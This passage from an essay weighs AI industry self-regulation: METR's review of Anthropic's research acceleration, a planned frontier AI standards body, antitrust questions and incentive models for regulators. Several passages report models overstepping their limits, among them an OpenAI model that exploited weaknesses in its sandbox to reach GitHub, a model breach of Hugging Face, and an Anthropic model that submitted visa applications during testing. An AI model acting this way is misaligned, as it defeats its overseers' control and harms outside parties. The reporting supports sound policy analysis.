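| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days' use of the model | Could review and edit it |
| Risk report on misaligned models, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
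| Research speed and the related part of the risk report, 5 November | Eleven weeks inside the company, about fifteen interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The first row comes from METR (2026), which did the work under an unpaid agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began their review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and expected later work to be done under different terms. The November assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

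An unpaid evaluator avoids TRUSTe's problem of depending on fees from the firms it certifies. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

### What METR found

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was far from certain about any of these figures. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3.

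This mattered because Anthropic had told the public something more reassuring in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than "a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

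The public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out the uncertainty. If the error in METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is roughly bell-shaped in percentage terms, the interval around it implies about a 40% chance that the true rate was above 2.

The factor of 2 was also close to a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's account of how close it was to the threshold therefore looked too optimistic. METR could compare the two versions only because it had access to the private report.

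METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore can't repeat the assessment. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

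That reason is plausible, since a rival would value details of what makes research faster. It also means that companies have the most reason to hide the evidence that is most informative about this risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's finding great weight and regrets the redactions (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Readers have to trust METR's judgment much as the public has to trust INPO's. But other operators see INPO's grades and can challenge them, while Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep the evidence from rivals, who could best judge it.

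### Hidden effort and harm to other people

Gehrig and Jost's club depends on customers eventually discovering low quality. An AI company's customers quickly discover whether a model writes good code, but they can't see how long the company tested it, how well the company guards the weights or what its unreleased models can do. A company that was careless about any of these would lose customers only after a leak or an accident, and perhaps not even then.

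Van Koten models a self-regulator that announces one rate of checks and applies another, which fits these promises fairly well. An honest company gets no credit for effort that a government can't see. Anthropic's two versions of the same risk report are a mild case, because the company shared the more candid one with an outsider.

Most of the accidents that have come to light affected parties other than the companies' customers. In 2026 an OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months earlier, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models unexpectedly caused breaches in sensitive computer systems. According to a State Department spokesman cited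 by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

Since these models weren't on sale, customers couldn't respond by refusing to buy them. The people affected ran other companies' computers or worked in a consulate, and any business they did with the developer was unrelated to the harm. A much worse accident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would also mainly harm people who had bought nothing from the company responsible.

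Lawsuits could make developers pay for some of this harm. Lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that OpenAI is liable even though the model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In the example of the two companies, a developer that expected to pay more than 20 of the 30 in harm would run its tests whatever its rival did, and wouldn't need to promise anything. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

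Public failures do hurt the whole industry, as happened to the Swiss regional banks after Thun. Duball traces the latest push for safety to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI has since joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats. The companies would have faced none of this pressure if the breach had stayed secret.

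## Would a self-regulatory body for frontier AI work?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to back up these separate promises with a common body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

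### From Hassabis's proposal to the September plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Companies would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led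 global AI watchdog* (2026).

The Trump administration considered a similar plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC, which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the new body. A draft executive order for the plan failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

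The most detailed summary of The Information's report, 李's Chinese-language *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger role. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

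The September plan differs from what Hassabis proposed.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees the body | None |
| Tests before release | The body runs them with federal agencies | The body sets standards for outside testers and may run tests itself |
| Who is covered | Any developer whose model passes the thresholds | Undecided, but probably not Meta or most developers of open models at first |
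| What happens if a model fails | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not set out |

Under the September plan, the authority would also write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide what companies must do to keep their earlier promises, and certify outside auditors. The companies have discussed several possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

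Two possible scientific advisers already have ties to the work the authority would judge. Beth Barnes runs METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports and might seek the authority's certificate. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Few people have the necessary expertise, so the authority may have to manage such conflicts rather than avoid them.

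### The arguments for and against

Hassabis argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing AI forward faster than anyone can understand it. A body with enough money could hire experts, buy the computing power for serious tests, and update the tests every few months. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. But they were all commenting on the July proposal, which included federal oversight, so they may not support a body without it.

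Critics object to the idea for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks self-regulation isn't viable because it creates conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

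The same body could be both too strict and too lenient, because in the models an industry tends to make a compulsory licence too strict and an optional certificate too easy to get. Gomez's worry therefore applies mainly to the later stage of Hassabis's proposal. The September plan looks more like an optional certificate, at least to begin with, so leniency is the more immediate danger.

According to 李's summary of The Information's report, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more basic doubt. The person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum, which already works on safety standards.

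That remark will prove right unless the authority gets its members to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Antitrust law limits what they can agree to.

### Joint standards and antitrust law

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Within days, subscribers sued, claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow development, which could harm people who pay for their products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that binding safety rules should come from governments, but they have not proved their allegations in court (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Collusion?*, 2026).

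A joint safety test and a joint slowdown raise different legal questions. Buyers can learn something about quality from a test, so a court would probably weigh the test's benefits to competition against its harms. A slowdown restricts what companies sell, and they might want one for reasons unrelated to safety.

Suppose four companies each spend 50 a year trying to overtake one another, and their market shares don't change. If they agree to halve their spending, they save 100 in total. If their customers lose 120 from slower progress, total surplus falls by 20. The agreement then raises welfare only if it prevents more than 20 of harm to outsiders. The companies would gain either way, so their willingness to slow down together is weak evidence that a slowdown is worthwhile.

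The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspects them of trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a formal exemption, and only one was open to it. Several want the government to issue guidance instead, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warns that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to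 cooperate on safety than the debate implies (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Another of the Chamber's experts points out that relying on existing law is a problem because the Supreme Court, in the engineers' case, refused to accept public safety as an excuse for restraining competition. In the example, a court might therefore have to ignore the harm to outsiders, even if the slowdown prevented 1,000 of it. Courts have good reason to distrust competitors who offer this excuse, but the rule may also block the agreement that would help outsiders most.

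The work reported in September, such as setting test standards and certifying auditors, is much easier to defend. The authority would still need to be careful about who interprets its standards. In *Hydrolevel*, the mechanical engineers' society had to pay damages because a member company had used its safety code against a rival. The new authority would face a similar risk because it would decide which of its founders' rivals count as frontier developers.

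### Would members have a reason to police one another?

Like nuclear operators, AI developers could all face severe restrictions after a disaster at one company. Suppose a self-regulatory body has three members, and a disaster at one would cost each of the others $2 billion and do $100 billion of harm to the public. An inspection that reduces the chance of that disaster by one percentage point would be worth $20 million to each of the other two members and $1 billion to the public.

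If the inspection costs $30 million, neither of the other members would pay for it alone, but a body that pooled their fees would. If it costs $50 million, even that body would refuse, although the public would gain 20 times the cost. A shared loss therefore gives members a reason to fund some inspections, but far fewer than the public needs.

A larger membership would help here. With twelve members, the inspection would be worth $220 million to the other eleven, because a disaster hurts every company, however many there are. The authority would lose some of this benefit if Meta and the developers of open models stayed out. A dozen members would still be few enough to watch closely. Thomas, who proposes a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, notes that a fraudster like Bernard Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers but would find it much harder to hide among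 a dozen AI companies.

Smaller accidents may have the opposite effect. If a security failure made customers leave one company for its rivals, as Arthur Andersen's clients did after Enron, the rivals could benefit. In the example, each rival that won $3 billion of new business would gain $1 billion overall and have no financial reason to prevent the accident. Members may therefore cooperate against disasters that threaten the whole industry while neglecting the smaller failures that would give early warning of them.

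### Can the authority see what its members do?

Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but AI companies compete on their methods. Anthropic has already withheld evidence about its research from the public because it could help rivals, so it is unlikely to let OpenAI's staff examine that evidence. The plan to certify outside auditors is a reasonable substitute for peer inspection. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe did. The authority could avoid this by collecting fees from all members and assigning the auditors itself.

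Companies can also prepare their models for a test they know. Hassabis suggests that the body should eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, because a model that has trained on the questions may score well without being safe.

A harder problem is that tests before release come too late for some accidents. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions, one of which was to post its results on the website GitHub. OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, an environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox and used them to reach GitHub. OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new safeguards. A review 30 days before release would not have prevented the incident. The breach of Hugging Face also happened during OpenAI's own testing. To prevent such accidents, the authority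 would need rules for how companies train and use models internally, and auditors who can check whether companies follow those rules.

Incident reports could reveal some of this, but a company may choose not to report an accident because doing so is embarrassing and the accident may never be discovered otherwise. The SRO in Núñez's model faces a similar choice about whether to disclose fraud it discovers. Penalties for failing to report would help, as would publishing the number of inspections the authority had carried out and their findings.

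### Leaving, expulsion and competitors outside

An AI company could leave a private authority and keep selling its models, while a broker that leaves FINRA has to leave the business. Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests, and an auditor would catch it half the time. Only a penalty above $1 billion would deter it. Losing its certificate might cost the company that much if large customers insisted on one, but nobody yet knows whether they would.

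The authority would also find it hard to expel a founder. If it had three members and expelled one, it would lose perhaps a third of its budget and all its influence over the company that most needed watching. A small membership makes cheating easier to detect but harder to punish by expulsion. Members could instead sign contracts that allow large fines, or post a bond that they would lose if they broke the rules. These penalties wouldn't need a new law, but the companies would have to agree to them.

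Nuclear operators have another reason to stay in their self-regulator: they could lose their insurance if they left. Insurers may not be able to discipline AI companies in the same way. Thomas points out that cybersecurity insurers have struggled to judge digital risks because companies keep the relevant data secret and it quickly goes out of date. These insurers have recently reduced risk by requiring well-known precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Those precautions are useful, but insurers can't judge from them whether a new kind of AI model is safe.

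Competitors outside the authority can also take sales from its members. Suppose each member loses $50 million of sales to them while it waits for a 30-day review. It will stay only if membership is worth more than that. If most of those competitors joined, the loss might fall to $10 million, so each company has more reason to join when others do. Meta's decision could therefore determine whether other companies join or stay out, but Meta has less reason to join if it expects to win customers from members waiting for their reviews.

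Foreign developers are harder to include. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. A law that required every model to pass a test before its sale in the United States would apply to Moonshot's American business, but not to a model that a foreign government built for its own military. An American authority also couldn't recall a model once its developer had published the weights.

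### Would the government step in?

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a self-regulatory organization polices its members properly when it expects the government to do any policing it leaves undone. In June 2026, the US government showed that it can stop a release when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

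But the threat encourages a strict SRO only if strictness makes intervention less likely. Suppose strict standards cost members $100 million and a freeze would cost them $1 billion. The standards pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a freeze by more than 10 percentage points. If the government would be equally likely to act whatever the SRO did, members would gain nothing from strictness. An improvised order can therefore frighten companies without making them more careful. Trump's dismissal of warnings about AI as "hoaxes" also weakens the incentive to be strict, because it suggests that a lenient SRO would go unpunished.

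CAISI could give the government the information it needs to respond more predictably. Some members of the companies' working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the new authority to add more. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that CAISI is thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. Checking whether the authority carries out the inspections it announces would take less work than repeating them, so this might be the best use of CAISI's limited staff.

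Existing laws provide some backing. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a thousandth of the $1 billion penalty needed in the earlier example, but it still makes it risky for a company to misrepresent what it does. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

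Three proposals in Congress would create a stronger threat. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

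Government evaluators inside the companies would address two of the authority's main weaknesses, because the government could see how careful the authority's members were and act if they weren't careful enough. But the authority could make these bills less likely to pass, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest, especially if every major developer joined. Legislators who want the authority to succeed therefore have a reason to keep working on a law after the authority opens.

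### Putting an SRO under federal supervision

Thomas would have Congress require every company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or spending on AI research, to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a new federal agency. The Frontier Model Forum, which every major developer except xAI belonged to in April 2026, would become the SRO. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and companies' safety staff could join the committees that write the technical rules.

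Thomas imagines a model that scores above a danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer released it anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the SRO did nothing. Small changes to the tests would take effect immediately, though the agency could later suspend them. Larger changes would need the agency's approval.

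This design would stop companies from avoiding the rules by leaving and would reduce the antitrust risk, since members would be following a system that Congress had created. Thomas argues that careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones. Thomas doubts that the rules would do much to keep out newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build. That reasoning applies less well to a developer that cheaply adapts someone else's open model and then finds itself above a threshold.

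The main weakness is that the body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with enormous political influence. Thomas suggests more independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. Such an agency would need its own experts and the courage to overrule very rich companies, both of which supporters of self-regulation often think governments lack.

Amodei would give the power to the government directly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred agency to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency would have the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants a federal regulator. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes one that draws on industry practice but can never lower a standard it has set. The regulator could also intervene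 in an emergency that its standards didn't cover, subject to prompt court review. A rule against lowering standards would protect them from lobbying, but it would also preserve mistakes, which are likely when nobody knows which tests work.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after the White House issued an executive order on AI security (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). All three founders of the planned authority have therefore supported some federal role, so a private body may not be their final aim.

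### Paying private regulators to look hard

In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, licensed private regulators would compete for AI companies' business. Competition should encourage them to find better and cheaper ways to check safety, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, so a lot depends on how the government rewards them.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han use a mathematical model to show how easily such a market can fail. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to act safely when their regulator is thorough, and a thorough regulator then earns nothing.

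Suppose a regulator is paid 100 for each unsafe company it catches, and checking a company thoroughly costs it 10. If the regulator is thorough, companies are safe, so it catches nobody and loses 10 per company. If it is lax, companies are unsafe, and even if it catches only a tenth of them, it earns an average of 10 per company, so it does better by being lax.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the payment is now 30. A thorough regulator earns 20 after its costs. A lax one earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed and 30 otherwise. Thoroughness therefore pays better if the government discovers more than a third of these failures.

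The government therefore still has to find out for itself whether models are safe. Thomas similarly objects that officials would have to run their own tests to know whether the private regulators' results were valid. But they wouldn't need to repeat every test. In the example, checking a random sample would be enough if it uncovered more than a third of the failures.

California's SB-813, which was pending in April 2026, would create independent verification organisations. A state commission would license them and set their standards, and companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, so Thomas doubts that the scheme could stop companies from competing by cutting safety. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, so those with legal protection would have less reason to look for dangers that the verifier's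 test doesn't cover.

Thomas describes a related proposal for private governing bodies. If one member had a serious enough safety failure, the government could withdraw the whole body's certificate, and every member would lose its legal protection. This would give members a reason to police one another even when a rival's accident would otherwise bring them new customers. But a body with only two or three members would have few members to watch one another, and the government might hesitate to punish careful companies for someone else's failure.

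| Design | Who sets the goals | Who checks companies | Can a company stay out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned private authority | Its members | Certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | Apparently | No known penalties |
| Supervised SRO | The SRO, with an agency's approval | The SRO, and the agency if necessary | No | A few powerful members may dominate |
| Federal agency | Government | Government | No | It may lack expertise and react slowly |
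| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulators | No | Companies may seek the most lenient one |
| Voluntary verification | State commission | Licensed verifiers | Yes | Legal protection weakens the incentive to prevent harm |

### Testing in stages

Whoever does the testing, a regulator can approve a model in two stages, first for a limited trial and then for general release. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits worth 50 but has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 in harm. Releasing it at once would lose 50 on average (50 − 100). Suppose also that a trial with 1% of users costs 4, does a hundredth of the harm if the model is dangerous, and reveals the danger. The trial's expected harm is 1, and the 90% chance that the model is safe to release is worth 45. The expected gain is therefore 45 − 4 − 1 = 40, which is better than either releasing the model immediately or banning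 it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) finds that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself when a system's effects on outsiders are very uncertain. But if testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid building dangerous systems, and testing catches some of the dangers that limited liability would lead them to ignore.

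A trial works only if a small release does little harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice meets that condition, since 1% of the users will receive about 1% of the advice. But if a model can break out of its test environment or help one user make a weapon, a single copy could do most of the damage. For those dangers, the first stage would have to take place before anyone outside the company used the model, and perhaps before the company itself used it widely. The planned authority could write rules for that stage, but its founders would have to give its auditors access to their most secret work.
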